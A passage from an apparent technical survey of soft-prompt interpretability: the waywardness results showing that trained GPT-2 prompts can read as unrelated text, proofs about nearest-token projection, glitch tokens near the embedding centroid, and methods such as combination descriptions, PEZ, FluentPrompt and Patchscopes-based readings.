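| SST-5 | 49.3% | 2.0% | 50.5% | 0.9% |
| AGNews | 87.3% | 0.8% | 90.4% | 1.4% |
| Subj | 89.2% | 1.5% | 85.6% | 4.1% |
| TREC | 86.0% | 2.3% | 88.1% | 0.5% |
| Mean | 80.7% | 1.4% | 81.1% | 1.6% |

Keeping the prompt near the words of a true description reduced accuracy about as much as keeping it near the wrong words. True descriptions did better on some datasets and worse on others, but these differences are probably noisy, since each dataset's result rests on only five descriptions. Subj alone accounts for about half of the total drop for true descriptions, and without it their drop would be slightly smaller than the drop for the wrong words. Even so, true descriptions lack the large advantage one would expect if the words described what the vectors were doing. Accuracy alone would not have shown which prompts had readings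 that matched their task.

This comparison has a ceiling effect, though. A constrained prompt can hardly do better than an unconstrained one, and the prompts near irrelevant text were already within 1.4% of that limit, so prompts near a true description had almost no room to outperform them. A harder task or a much shorter prompt might have revealed an advantage.

The comparison also doesn't measure how often nearest-token readings mislead when nobody has tried to disguise the prompt, because the researchers deliberately trained the prompts to have irrelevant readings. It does show that a working prompt whose nearest tokens describe task A may not do task A. How often this happens with undisguised prompts is a separate question with its own evidence.

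### The missing round trip

When a prompt's reading matches the target exactly, the round-trip test only requires running the model on *E*(*t*), the target text as an ordinary prompt. Training started from *E*(*t*), so the researchers could have run this test with one extra evaluation per text and dataset.

Khashabi and colleagues write that a large γ leads to poor accuracy, which implies that the target texts work badly as ordinary prompts, but their paper does not report the accuracy of those texts when used as prompts. *Toward Human Readable Prompt Tuning* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2022) credits them with showing that performance falls significantly when nearest tokens replace an effective prompt. It probably does fall, but their tables do not include that comparison.

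The closest substitute is the accuracy of GPT-2 Large with no prompt and no training, which Min and colleagues measured on the same five datasets. Their figures are averages over four wordings of the answers:

| Dataset | No prompt (Min and colleagues) | Prompt that reads as unrelated text (Khashabi and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 63.0% | 91.9% |
| SST-5 | 27.5% | 49.3% |
| AGNews | 59.8% | 87.3% |
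| Subj | 51.0% | 89.2% |
| TREC | 38.7% | 86.0% |

The trained vectors add between 22 and 47 percentage points. If the target texts did not help the model, the share of that gain retained after a round trip would be about zero.

A text can help a model without describing the task. Shi and colleagues searched for ordinary tokens that would improve GPT-2 Large on SST-2. In their setup, the model scored 66.5% with an empty prompt and 87.5% with the fragment *Kubrick, "The Shining* as its prompt. Suppose a trained prompt with 91.9% accuracy had that fragment as its nearest-token reading. The retained share of the accuracy gain would be roughly (87.5 − 66.5) / (91.9 − 66.5), or 0.83. The reading would be fairly faithful in its effect on the model, but a person would learn from it only that the task had something to do with films.

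This makes the missing number more important. Shi and colleagues found their fragment by searching with labelled reviews, so a random sentence or the `clamp` function is unlikely to work as well. On AGNews, the best text from their search reached 82.6%, while the prompts with unrelated readings reached 87.3%. It would be surprising if many of the 62 texts performed nearly as well as the vectors. The published experiment proves that the readings were uninformative to people. It is very likely, but not proven, that they were also unfaithful to the model.

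### When irrelevant instructions work as text

A sceptic can press this point further. Language models sometimes do a task well when the prompt is plain text about something else, so an irrelevant reading might be no sign that the projection failed. The best-known evidence comes from Webson and Pavlick (2021), in *Do Prompt-Based Models Really Understand the Meaning of their Prompts?*

They used natural language inference, in which the model decides whether one sentence follows from another, and wrote more than 30 templates to put around the two sentences. Some templates asked the right question, such as whether we are justified in saying the second sentence given the first. Some set a different task, such as deciding whether the first sentence is sports news. Others inserted an irrelevant remark, such as that soup stock becomes too strong if bonito flakes boil for more than a few seconds.

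With 4 to 256 training examples, models learned as fast with the irrelevant remarks as with proper instructions. This held for models ranging from 235 million weights to GPT-3's 175 billion. Misleading questions did somewhat worse, and templates with no added text usually did much worse. The required answer words mattered far more than the instructions. When Webson and Pavlick swapped "yes" and "no" in an otherwise good template, one model's median accuracy fell by 22.2 points at 32 examples.

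Most of these results don't carry over to continuous prompts, because in most of the few-shot runs training changed the model's weights, so the examples could teach the task regardless of the template's wording. GPT-3's weights stayed fixed, but its prompt contained 16 solved examples, which are highly relevant text. In the waywardness experiments, the model is frozen and the prompt contains no examples, so any gain from training must come from the vectors.

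The fairest comparison is with Webson and Pavlick's tests without examples, where every model scored only slightly above chance except the T0 models, which had been trained to follow written instructions. GPT-2 had no such training, so these results give little reason to expect that the `clamp` function would make it evaluate films.

The T0 results are harder to dismiss. The most heavily trained version, T0++, scored 78% on inference when the template asked whether the text was grammatically correct, the same as with one of the proper instructions. With a remark about the inflections of Middle English, it scored 72%. *Are Language Models Worse than Humans at Following Prompts?* (Webson, Loo and colleagues, 2023) helps to explain this by giving the same kinds of prompts to people. With the Middle English remark between the two sentences, people scored 79% on inference, T0++ 83% and GPT-4 75%.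 Two sentences and a choice between "yes" and "no" are apparently enough to suggest the task to both people and models.

Some of the datasets in the waywardness experiments may also suggest their own task. GPT-2 Large gets 63% on film reviews without any prompt, so a prompt there partly strengthens something the model already tends to do. Subj is a better test because the model scores 51.0% on it without a prompt, which is close to chance for two labels. An irrelevant text therefore couldn't score well just by leaving the model's default behavior in place, yet prompts with unrelated readings reached 89.2%.

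The objection still serves as a warning that an odd reading is not automatically unfaithful, and that only substituting the text for the vectors can show whether it is. This may become less of a problem as models get better at following instructions. Webson and colleagues found that people given a misleading instruction did what it asked, while T0++ and another instruction-trained model mostly kept doing natural language inference. GPT-4 behaved more like the people, though its behavior varied a lot between prompts. If a model does what its text prompt asks, an instruction for the wrong task would usually be a poor substitute for vectors that make it do the right one.

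### Untested on newer models

The largest model in these experiments has 1.5 billion weights. Qwen3.8-27B has about 18 times as many, a separate output matrix, and training in following instructions, which GPT-2 lacks. If the trend with size continued, misleading prompts would reduce accuracy even less in current models. But instruction training could make vectors near a wrong instruction harder to repurpose. Instruction texts reduced GPT-2's accuracy more than other texts did, which hints that this might matter.

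The tasks are also narrow. A classification prompt only has to shift the model's probabilities among two to six fixed answers. A prompt that makes a model write a program or carry out a plan over many steps has to influence hundreds of consecutive tokens, which may be harder to do with vectors that stay near an arbitrary text. Khashabi and colleagues mention text generation in a footnote as a possible extension but do not test it.

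Nobody appears to have published a rerun of the target-text experiment on a newer or larger model, and later papers mostly cite the result as settled. Kongsomjit, Goyal and Whitehill (2026), in *Learning to Translate from Soft to Hard LLM Prompts*, worked with Llama-3.1-8B and included the same five datasets, but they tested other ways of turning prompts into text. Patel, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Interpretable Soft Prompts*, tried to make prompts more readable, using models even smaller than GPT-2 Large. In one experiment, they searched over ordinary tokens, rewarding both accuracy on SST-2 and text to which a language model assigns high probability. Accuracy fell from 81% to 71%, and the prompt changed from "Role Owner Media Widget profoundly" to "Buffer Response Pattern Cache absolutely", which is evidently no closer to describing film reviews.

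Other work on newer models is consistent with waywardness but does not test it. *Soft Prompting Might Be a Bug, Not a Feature* (Bailey, Ahdritz and colleagues, 2023) found that trained prompts occupy different regions of the embedding space from natural language. A researcher's post, *Contextualized soft prompts are interpretable* (2026), lists "London" among the nearest tokens of a prompt that makes Gemma 3 4B concise, though nobody had trained that prompt to mislead. The closest to an extension is *Prompt Obfuscation for Large Language Models* (2024), which uses continuous prompts to keep the function of a written system prompt while hiding its wording. It aims to make the original text unrecoverable, a weaker requirement than making the vectors read as a different text chosen by the experimenter.

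## Why one text covers vectors with different effects

Khashabi and colleagues explain waywardness in two steps. First, nearest-token projection is many-to-one, so infinitely many continuous prompts have the same nearest tokens. This is a theorem, at least for distance measures that are metrics. Second, a deep network can produce very different outputs for prompts that have the same nearest tokens. This is an intuition, supported by experiments in which training found working prompts whose nearest tokens spelled unrelated texts.

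### The region around a token

Nearest-token projection divides the space of vectors into regions, one for each token. Under Euclidean distance, these regions are called Voronoi cells. For example, if a vocabulary has three tokens, with A at (1, 0), B at (2, 1) and C at (0, −1), then A is halfway between the other two. A vector (*x*, *y*) is closer to A than to B when *x* + *y* is below 2, and closer to A than to C when *x* + *y* is above 0. A's cell is therefore a diagonal strip between two parallel lines. It contains both (1, 0.3), which is 0.3 units from A, and (100, −99), which is about 140 units away.

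Each vector in a prompt has its own cell to stay in. Suppose a prompt for GPT-2 Large has 14 vectors of 1,280 numbers each. For an exact reading, each vector has to be closer to its own token than to any of the other 50,256, which makes about 700,000 inequalities. These inequalities limit how far the numbers can move but don't fix any of them, so training can still vary all 17,920 numbers in the prompt, at least slightly.

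### The proof of Proposition 1

Proposition 1 of Khashabi and colleagues holds that, under any metric, every token is the nearest token of infinitely many vectors. A metric *m* gives a distance of zero only between a point and itself, gives the same distance in both directions, and obeys the triangle inequality, which means that a detour through a third point is never shorter than the direct route. The proof goes as follows:

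1. Choose a token *i*, and let *d*′ be the distance from its embedding *e*ᵢ to the nearest other token embedding. If no two tokens have the same embedding, *d*′ is above zero.
2. Consider the ball of all vectors *v* that lie less than *d*′/2 from *e*ᵢ.
3. For any other token *j*, the triangle inequality gives *m*(*e*ᵢ, *e*ⱼ) ≤ *m*(*e*ᵢ, *v*) + *m*(*v*, *e*ⱼ). The left side is at least *d*′ and the first term on the right is below *d*′/2, so *m*(*v*, *e*ⱼ) must be above *d*′/2.
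4. Every vector in the ball is therefore closer to *e*ᵢ than to any other token, and projects to token *i*.
5. Around each vector in the ball there is a smaller ball that still fits inside the first. This makes the ball an open set, and an open set in ordinary space contains infinitely many vectors.

In the three-token example, A is about 1.41 from both B and C, so the ball around A has a radius of about 0.71. The proof guarantees only that this ball lies in the cell, and the strip extends far beyond it.

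The last step fails for some unusual metrics. In the discrete metric, any two different points are at distance 1, so a ball of radius ½ contains only its own centre. Every vector that isn't a token embedding is then equally far from all the tokens. If ties always go to the same token, each other token is the reading of only one vector, its own embedding. Nobody would read a prompt with this metric, and the proof works for Euclidean distance. It also works for cosine similarity if we measure distance by the angle between vectors, which obeys the triangle inequality. Each token then gets a cone of directions, provided no two embeddings point the same way.

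### Tokens that cannot rank first

The proof does not cover the dot product, which is not a metric. Khashabi and colleagues define the projection using a non-metric distance, although they describe such distances in a footnote as an unnatural edge case.

As the earlier four-token example showed, a token that is an average of others never has the strictly highest dot product. Here A is the midpoint of B and C, so at best it ties with them. For (1, −1), for example, all three score 1. If ties go to B, no vector in the plane reads as A. The waywardness hypothesis makes a claim about every text, so under the dot product a single token like A would make it false as stated.

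The many-to-one claim still holds for tokens that can rank first. Suppose *v* gives token *i* the strictly highest score. Doubling *v* doubles every score, so *i* still ranks first. A small enough change to *v* also leaves *i* first, because there are only finitely many other tokens. The vectors for which *i* ranks first therefore form a cone, which contains infinitely many vectors but may not include *i*'s own embedding.

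Whether this exception matters depends on how many real tokens are like A. *Stolen Probability* estimated that there were 6,155 such words in a small language model with 50-dimensional embeddings and 2,064 in one with 200 dimensions. *Low-Rank Softmax Can Have Unargmaxable Classes in Theory but Rarely in Practice* (Grivas, Bogoychev and Lopez, 2022) replaced the estimate with an exact test. For each token, the program searches for a vector that gives that token the highest score, starting from the token's own output vector. Whenever another token scores higher, the program reflects the vector across the boundary between the two. If 2,500 such steps fail, a slower method, linear programming, determines whether such a vector exists.

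Grivas and colleagues found no such tokens in seven language models, including a GPT-2 model. Thirteen of the 143 translation models they tested had some, mostly rare or garbled fragments. However, those models also add a constant to each token's score, which the projection does not do. *Why do Nearest Neighbor Language Models Work?* (2023) used the same code on two more language models and found none. With 10,000 random vectors, Grivas and colleagues expect none beyond about 30 dimensions. The waywardness experiments used vectors with at least 768 dimensions, so such tokens probably did not occur there.

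Trained embeddings aren't random, though, and GPT-J may be an exception. It is an open model with 6 billion weights and the same 50,257 tokens as GPT-2. The post *Explaining SolidGoldMagikarp by looking at it from random) describes a test that recorded which token had the highest dot product with each of 3 million random directions. When random vectors replaced GPT-J's embeddings, every token came first between 16 and 146 times. With the real embeddings, some tokens came first as often as 1,760 times and 510 never did. A token with a very narrow cone could be missing by chance, so this doesn't prove that all 510 are like A. The 510 include 72 of the first 93 entries in the vocabulary, which are the digits, letters and punctuation marks of a standard keyboard. A dot-product reading of a GPT-J prompt might therefore rarely include a single-character token, whatever the prompt does.

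### Proposition 2 and random projections

In Proposition 2, Khashabi and colleagues extend the many-to-one claim to almost all conceivable projections. They argue that if a projection is drawn "uniformly" from all the ways of assigning a token to every vector, then with probability 1 each token gets infinitely many vectors. But they don't define this uniform distribution, and there is no standard one over such a large set. Their proof also treats two infinite collections as equally probable because they have equally many members, though equal size doesn't imply equal probability. The intervals from 0 to 1 and from 0 to 2 contain equally many points, yet a number drawn uniformly between 0 and 2 falls in the first interval only half the time.

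One could repair the proposition by choosing a token for each vector independently and uniformly at random. In any infinite list of vectors, each token would then come up infinitely often with probability 1. But this projection would assign unrelated tokens to neighbouring vectors, so the result has little bearing on projections that people use. The argument for waywardness requires only a region for each token in the target text, under the measure that the investigator has chosen.

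### Central tokens as frequent neighbours

Some regions cover far more of the relevant space than others. Rumbelow and Watkins (2023), in *SolidGoldMagikarp (plus, prompt generation)*, grouped token embeddings into clusters and looked up the token nearest to the centre of each. The same odd strings, including " SolidGoldMagikarp", " TheNitromeFan" and "cloneembedreportprint", kept appearing for unrelated clusters, and they rarely belonged to those clusters. In GPT-J, many of them were among the tokens closest to the centroid, the average of all token embeddings. Rumbelow and Watkins suspect that these strings were common in the text used to build the vocabulary but nearly absent from the text used to train the models, so training barely changed their embeddings.

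Measurements in *Mapping the semantic void*, a post on GPT-J's embedding space, help to explain why such tokens are near so many others. GPT-J's token embeddings have a length of about 2, and their centroid is 1.72 from the origin. Most tokens are about 1 from the centroid, while " SolidGoldMagikarp" is only 0.06 from it. In 4,096 dimensions, two unrelated tokens will typically lie in nearly perpendicular directions from the centroid. If they are exactly perpendicular, these lengths give:

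| Measure | Ordinary token and an unrelated one | Ordinary token and the centroid |
|---|---|---|
| Euclidean distance (smaller is closer) | 1.41 | 1.00 |
| Cosine similarity (larger is closer) | 0.75 | 0.86 |
| Dot product (larger is closer) | 2.95 | 2.95 |

Under the first two measures, an ordinary token is closer to a token at the centre than to an unrelated ordinary token. This fits the follow-up post, *SolidGoldMagikarp II* (2023), in which Rumbelow and Watkins listed nearest neighbours by cosine distance and found the odd tokens near almost any token they tried. This is called hubness. *Prediction hubs are context-informed frequent tokens in LLMs* (2025) defines a hub as a point that is among the nearest neighbours of many others, and notes that Euclidean comparisons between vocabulary vectors may produce hubs because distances in high dimensions tend to be similar.

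The dot product has the opposite effect. The centroid is an average of tokens, so a token exactly at the centroid can't rank first. Rumbelow and Watkins identified 133 tokens as truly weird, and 85 of them were among the 510 that never ranked first in the random-direction test. In GPT-J, the choice of measure can therefore determine whether a token turns up constantly or never.

Nearest-token readings can also mislead when a vector is an average. An even mixture of three unrelated GPT-J tokens would be 0.58 from the centroid but 0.82 from each of the three. Its nearest token by Euclidean distance would therefore be one of the odd central tokens, not one of the three. Cluster centres are averages too, which is probably why the odd tokens appeared there. Averaged messages like those CIPHER sends could be misread in the same way in GPT-J if the sender spread its probabilities evenly.

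The tokens closest to the centroid differ between models. In the smallest GPT-2 model, they are again the odd tokens, at a distance of about 1.5 compared with an average of 3.39. In the largest, the odd tokens are the farthest out, at about 3.3 compared with an average of 1.84, and the closest are common words such as "It", "That" and "There". A reading full of those words might reflect the shape of the embedding table more than the prompt.

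### Different effects within one region

A many-to-one reading can be harmless. If a language model replaced every input vector with its nearest token before doing anything else, infinitely many vectors would share each reading, but they would all have the same effect. Waywardness requires both that many vectors share a nearest token and that the network's output vary among them.

A toy model with the same three tokens shows how this can happen. The model classifies reviews by computing a score of 20*y* from the vector (*x*, *y*), ignoring *x*. A standard function then converts the score into the probability of the answer "positive", with a score of 0 giving 50%.

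| Vector | Nearest token (Euclidean) | Distance from A | Score | Probability of "positive" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0), the embedding of A | A | 0 | 0 | 50% |
| (1, 0.3) | A | 0.3 | 6 | 99.8% |
| (1, −0.3) | A | 0.3 | −6 | 0.2% |
| (4, 0) | B | 3 | 0 | 50% |

The second and third vectors have the same reading but opposite effects. The fourth is ten times as far from A and reads as B, yet it has exactly the effect of A.

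Distance does limit the change in output if the model's sensitivity is known. Let *K* be the largest factor by which the model can magnify a change in its input. Then the output changes by at most *K* times the distance moved:

|*f*(*v*) − *f*(*e*ᵢ)| ≤ *K* · ‖*v* − *e*ᵢ‖

In the toy model *K* is 20, so a move of 0.3 can change the score by up to 6. A small distance therefore guarantees a small change only when *K* is also small, and in a deep network the magnification can build up from layer to layer. GPT-2 Large has 36 layers. If each layer magnified some change by 20%, the total factor would be 1.2³⁶, or about 700, and a shift of 0.01 at the input would become 7 at the output. The total shift also grows with the number of vectors. If each of 100 prompt vectors moves by 0.1, the prompt as a whole moves by 1.

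These numbers are illustrative, not measurements of GPT-2. Real layers magnify changes in some directions and shrink them in others, so most small changes to a prompt will have much less effect than the bound allows. But training uses the gradient to find the changes that reduce the loss fastest, so the change it makes to a prompt is more likely to be in a direction to which the model is sensitive than a random change would be.

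Khashabi and colleagues argue from depth, citing theoretical work on how deeper networks can compute more complicated functions of their inputs and pointing to the greater waywardness of larger GPT-2 models. The theory is about deep networks in general and doesn't show that one particular trained model has a good prompt for every task in every region. The trend with size is also ambiguous, because the GPT-2 models get wider as they get deeper, from 12 layers and 768 numbers per vector to 48 layers and 1,600. A 14-token prompt therefore has 10,752 adjustable numbers in the smallest model and 22,400 in the largest, which could explain the trend just as well. The better evidence for the second step is that the search succeeded on five tasks with dozens of texts.

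### Distance and behaviour in real models

Patel and colleagues propose the average squared distance from a prompt's vectors to their nearest tokens as one of three measures of faithfulness. The other two are forms of the round-trip test. Distance takes the least compute because it doesn't require running the model, but that also makes it the weakest measure. Patel and colleagues suspect that the space between tokens, which the model never encounters in training, is "highly jagged and unruly". If so, a small distance would be even weaker evidence of faithfulness.

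The space around GPT-J's tokens seems smoother than that, at least for some questions. *Mapping the semantic void* subtracted increasing amounts of a direction that encodes the first letter "h" from the embedding of " hatred", and asked GPT-J to define each result. Subtracting one unit removed the embedding's component along that direction, and subtracting two reversed it. At 10 units, GPT-J still defined the vector as a strong feeling of dislike or hostility. At 20 the definition became circular, and at 40 it was "a person who is not a member of a particular group".

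The same kind of move affected spelling at a much shorter distance. Earlier experiments described in the post found that subtracting a suitable amount of a first-letter direction made GPT-J answer that "icon" does not begin with "I". The model could still define almost all the words whose first letter it now got wrong. One displacement can evidently change the answer to one question without changing the answer to another, so no single distance is safe for every use of a vector.

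The post also collects GPT-J's definitions of random points at fixed distances from the centroid. Close to the centroid, nearly all the definitions are about people who do or don't belong to a group. Animals begin to appear at a distance of about 1.2 and plants at about 2.4. At these distances, the nearest token to a random point by Euclidean distance is almost certainly one of the central tokens, because an ordinary token would be closer only if the point lay in much the same direction. A nearest-token reading would therefore return one of a handful of garbled strings for points that GPT-J defines as quite different things.

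Trained prompts can be far from their nearest tokens too. *Composable Soft-Prompt Distillation of RL Experts* compares prompt vectors with the tokens they started from. In every model tested, 84% to 100% of the vectors were still nearest to their starting token after training. In five of the models, however, the median cosine similarity to that token was only 0.25 to 0.34, or an angle of 70 to 76 degrees. The changes from the starting point also lay in fewer directions than random changes would have. These changes apparently contain what the prompts learned, and projecting a vector to its nearest token discards them.

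The waywardness experiments didn't force the vectors to stay close to their targets either. With γ at 0.01, moving every vector five units from its token would add only 0.25 to the loss, while guessing between two labels gives a loss of 0.69. Five units is large for GPT-2, where the average token is 3.39 units from the centroid in the smallest model and 1.84 in the largest. Vectors that read as the `clamp` function may therefore have ended up far from its tokens.

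GPT-OSS, OpenAI's open-weight model, was the exception in the distillation experiments. Its prompt vectors kept a cosine similarity of 0.999 to their starting tokens, an angle of less than three degrees. Yet its prompt for maths problems made the model more likely to write "But" or "Check" and question a result before going on. Cosine similarity ignores length, so the vectors may have grown or shrunk a good deal.

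## The case that the vectors can be read by other means

A nearest-token reading may be uninformative because of the projection. Khashabi and colleagues left open whether a better method could translate continuous prompts into human language, or whether no method could because prompts and language occupy different spaces. Several groups have since argued that words can describe the vectors' content, and that it is a mistake to look for one token per vector. Some describe each vector with several tokens, some train prompts restricted to real tokens, and some use a language model to describe a whole prompt.

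### Several tokens per vector

Ju, Zheng and colleagues (2023), in *Is Continuous Prompt a Combination of Discrete Prompts?*, write each prompt vector *p* as a weighted sum of token embeddings:

*p* ≈ *r*₁*e*₁ + *r*₂*e*₂ + … + *r*ᵥ*e*ᵥ

An ordinary token is the special case in which one weight is 1 and the rest are 0. Their Combination Hypothesis holds that, for any *p*, some combination lies at least as close to it as the nearest token does. This must be true, because the nearest token is itself a combination. The harder problem is that too many combinations fit *p*. BERT-base, the model they used, has 30,522 tokens and 768 numbers per embedding, which gives 768 equations in 30,522 unknowns. If the embeddings span the space, infinitely many sets of weights reproduce *p* exactly.

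Those sets can have no token in common. In the earlier example, where token A's embedding is the midpoint of B's and C's, that embedding can be described exactly as A alone or as half B plus half C.

Ju and colleagues therefore consider only the 1,500 most frequent tokens in the task's own dataset, keep the weights non-negative, and penalise large weights so that most end up near zero. Training minimises the distance between the combination and *p*, plus a penalty that is larger for tokens that, when used alone as a prompt, make the model's predictions differ from those that *p* produces.

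They tested the result with a round-trip test, replacing the original vectors with the combinations, and did the same with the nearest tokens. Each prompt had three vectors, trained on 100 examples per label.

| Dataset | Random prompt | Trained prompt | Nearest tokens | Combinations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 49.9% | 78.4% | 49.9% | 75.2% |
| IMDB (film reviews) | 51.8% | 71.5% | 50.1% | 66.8% |
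| Amazon (product reviews) | 50.4% | 78.1% | 50.1% | 69.7% |
| AGNews | 39.7% | 86.5% | 49.6% | 74.2% |

The combinations retained 70% to 89% of the trained prompts' gain over the random prompt. The nearest tokens retained about a fifth of that gain on AGNews and none on the other three datasets. So a description in terms of tokens can preserve most of a prompt's effect even where the nearest tokens preserve none of it.

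It is less clear that the combinations describe the original vectors. On SST-2, they were hardly any closer to the trained vectors than the nearest tokens were, with an average squared distance of 0.0025 compared with 0.0026. Their higher accuracy probably comes mostly from the second term of the loss, which uses the model's predictions on task examples. If so, the combination is better understood as a new prompt with similar effects than as a description of the old one.

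A check with known answers supports the same conclusion. Ju and colleagues applied their method to three prompts made of ordinary words. For the exact embedding of "cat", the method gave "cat" 1.3% of the weight and spread the rest over a jumble of other words. For "exactly", it gave "exactly" 0.9% and "completely" more than 20%. A nearest-token search by Euclidean distance would have recovered every word. Ju and colleagues explain that "cat" is no use for the task of judging films, so the second term could not help to find it. A method that mainly finds words useful for the task will tend to return a task-related description for any vector, especially when the candidate words come from the task's dataset.

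The descriptions led to one successful prediction. For SST-2, the tokens nearest the first vector were "the", "his", "of", a full stop and "him". The combinations gave high weights to "something", "quality", "taste" and "drama", which suggested that the prompt made BERT judge whether anything was good or bad, not just films. Ju and colleagues added "The food tastes delicious" to negative reviews and "The food tastes unpalatable" to positive ones. Accuracy fell from 78.4% to 52.3%, and from 86.9% to 2.5% for a prompt trained on the full dataset. But the added sentence came directly before the prompt, where any contrary opinion might have had the same effect, and they report no comparison with an opinion that avoids the listed words.

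The combinations were harder to interpret on AGNews. The highest weights for the first vector went to "Free", "than" and "toward", while its nearest tokens were "National", "2005" and "2004", which look more like news. Ju and colleagues accept that many of these tokens are noise.

### Prompts made of real tokens

If training produces a prompt made of real token embeddings, the prompt can be read directly as text. Each vector's nearest token is the token it came from, at least under Euclidean distance, so converting the prompt to tokens and back leaves it unchanged. The remaining questions are how much this restriction reduces accuracy and whether the resulting text makes sense.

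Gradient descent doesn't suit this search well, because tokens are isolated points and a gradient gives only a small move. The obvious method is to take a step, replace each vector by its nearest token embedding, and continue from there. If the step is too short to reach another token, the replacement cancels it. Wen, Jain and colleagues (2023), in *Hard Prompts Made Easy*, avoid this with an algorithm called PEZ, which keeps a continuous copy of the prompt:

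1. Start the continuous prompt *P* at the embeddings of randomly chosen tokens.
2. Project each vector of *P* to its nearest token, which gives a text prompt *P*′.
3. Run the model on *P*′ and compute the gradient of the loss there.
4. Use this gradient to change *P*, and leave *P*′ alone.
5. Repeat from step 2. After the last round, project *P* once more and output the tokens.

Suppose two tokens lie on a line, at 0 and 1, and every step moves the prompt 0.2 towards 1. The obvious method moves the prompt to 0.2, projects it back to 0, and never gets any further. In PEZ, *P* moves to 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6, and at 0.6 the projection switches to the other token. Wen and colleagues took the idea from work on neural networks with binary weights, where small updates get lost in the same way.

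On SST-2 with GPT-2 Large, the input template alone scored 80.8%, prompts from PEZ 88.1% and a continuous prompt 93.4%. Restricting the search to real tokens kept about 58% of the continuous prompt's gain. PEZ prompts also worked in other models, which continuous prompts generally can't do. In OPT-6.7B, an open model from Meta, PEZ prompts found using GPT-2 Large and a small reward for fluency raised accuracy from 58.7% to 72.4%. Many PEZ prompts made no sense to people. The coherent ones for AGNews included "BBC" and "Brian blog", which hint at news but give no instruction to sort it.

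FluentPrompt, the method of Shi and colleagues that found *Kubrick, "The Shining*, does project after every step. It adds random noise to each step, which produces a wider variety of prompts, and reduces the noise over time. It also rewards fluent text by minimising a weighted sum of two terms:

λ₁ × (−log Pr(correct label)) + λ₂ × (−log Pr(prompt text))

With 0.3% of the weight on fluency, the prompts became more probable as language, and average accuracy rose from 87.6% to 88.9% on SST-2 and from 75.3% to 86.4% on Amazon reviews. Yet Shi and colleagues found no prompt that stated the task. They suggest this may be because GPT-2 was not trained to follow instructions.

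The effective texts were alike partly in topic and partly in a statistical effect. A model may favour one answer whatever the input. To measure this, Shi and colleagues combined each prompt with a neutral sentence such as "This is a movie review" and recorded how evenly the model divided its probability among the labels. Prompts that produced a more even division tended to be more accurate, with rank correlations of 0.61 on SST-2, 0.75 on Amazon and 0.43 on AGNews. One SST-2 prompt, made up of the word "disappointing" and some punctuation, reached 84.4% accuracy. It may work by offsetting a tendency to answer "positive". A person could read this prompt exactly as the model received it and still badly misunderstand what it was for.

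### Faithful text and readable text

Patel and colleagues give the two requirements separate names. A prompt is faithful if its nearest tokens capture what the vectors do, and scrutable if those tokens make sense to a person. They measure scrutability by perplexity under GPT-2 XL, the largest GPT-2 model:

perplexity = exp(average over the prompt's tokens of −log Pr(token | the tokens before it))

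A perplexity of 10 means the model was about as uncertain at each token as if it were choosing among ten equally likely ones. Lower perplexity is supposed to mean more readable text.

Patel and colleagues' main test used RLPrompt, a method that trains a small network to propose prompts of real tokens and rewards it for the accuracy those prompts achieve. Its prompts are faithful by construction, so the researchers could add a reward for low perplexity and measure how much accuracy fell as the prompts were made more readable. With five tokens, the result was the ten-point drop on SST-2 described earlier. With 15 tokens, accuracy fell from 0.78 to 0.69, and the sample prompt consisted of "Site", "Manager" and "State", each repeated several times. When perplexity was the only reward, the prompt became "Options" followed by a long run of "Info", and accuracy was 0.5, no better than guessing.

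Repeated words have low perplexity because they are easy to predict, so the reward did not improve readability much, even though performance fell by ten points. Patel and colleagues conclude that readability and performance trade off, but accept that perplexity may be a poor measure of readability. Shi and colleagues, using a larger model and a different search, found that a small reward for fluency improved accuracy. The trade-off may therefore depend on the method and on how strongly it rewards fluency.

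Patel and colleagues also report that PEZ failed on BoolQ, a dataset of yes/no questions. With the small T5 model, the best continuous prompt answered 62% correctly, while PEZ scored 38%, the same as no prompt. The two scores add up to 100%, as they would if the model answered "yes" to every question with one prompt and "no" to every question with the other. If that happened, the continuous prompt hadn't learned to answer the questions either, and the gap is weak evidence against PEZ.

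### Why a reward for readability can backfire

One might hope to train a continuous prompt that both solves the task and has a readable projection, simply by rewarding both. Khashabi and colleagues write this goal as the search for a prompt *P* that maximises

Pr(*D* | *P*) × Pr(proj(*P*))

The first factor is the probability that the model gives the right answers on the dataset *D*, so it measures usefulness. The second is the probability of the nearest-token text as ordinary language, so it measures readability. But the model computes its answers from the vectors, while the second factor depends only on the text, so the formula doesn't require the text to be related to the answers.

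Waywardness makes this gap easy to exploit. The search can start from a very common phrase and look for a prompt that solves the task among the vectors that project to it. Suppose one prompt reads as "Decide whether this film review is positive", with a text probability of 10⁻¹⁵, and another as "Thank you very much for your time", with a probability of 10⁻¹⁰. If both solve the task equally well, the formula scores the polite phrase 100,000 times higher. Usefulness is unlikely to offset this difference, since in the waywardness experiments prompts near a true description of the task did no better on average than prompts near irrelevant text. Khashabi and colleagues call such solutions degenerate.

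Searching over word weights instead of vectors doesn't avoid the problem. As they point out, any set of probabilities over words corresponds to a weighted average of embeddings, which is another continuous prompt. Ju and colleagues' descriptions have a similar weakness. The weights in them also aren't unique, so a reward for readable words could favor an attractive description without making it more accurate.

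PEZ and FluentPrompt do close the gap, because they compute usefulness from the projected tokens:

Pr(*D* | *E*(proj(*P*))) × Pr(proj(*P*))

Both factors now apply to the same text, so a readable phrase that doesn't help the model scores badly. But the search can no longer use the vectors between tokens, where the better prompts are. A phrase can also still be fluent and effective but unrelated to any description of the task, as the Kubrick prompt is.

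### A language model as the reader

The third approach uses a model to interpret the vectors in words, instead of replacing them one by one. Patchscopes, a framework from 2024, takes the vectors that a model computes at some layer while processing one input and inserts them into a second run of a model on a different text. That text is written so that the model continues it with a description of whatever the inserted vectors represent. According to *Calibrated Reading of Latent Reasoning and Communication* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), SelfIE also interprets vectors by inserting them into a model this way, while LatentQA trains a model on sets of vectors, questions about them and correct answers. Unlike an unembedding readout, these methods can produce whole sentences that draw on all the vectors together.

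Ramati, Gottesman and Geva (2024), in *Eliciting Textual Descriptions from Representations of Continuous Prompts*, applied Patchscopes to continuous prompts under the name InSPEcT. They object to nearest tokens partly because the projection assumes that each vector has a meaning of its own. Their method works as follows:

1. Run the model on the continuous prompt and save its vectors at a chosen layer.
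2. Write a second text that lists descriptions of several other tasks with their answer labels, followed by a row of placeholders, one for each prompt vector.
3. Run the model on this text, and at a chosen layer overwrite the placeholders' vectors with the saved ones.
4. Let the model continue writing. If it treats the inserted vectors as one more task description, it should put that description into words.

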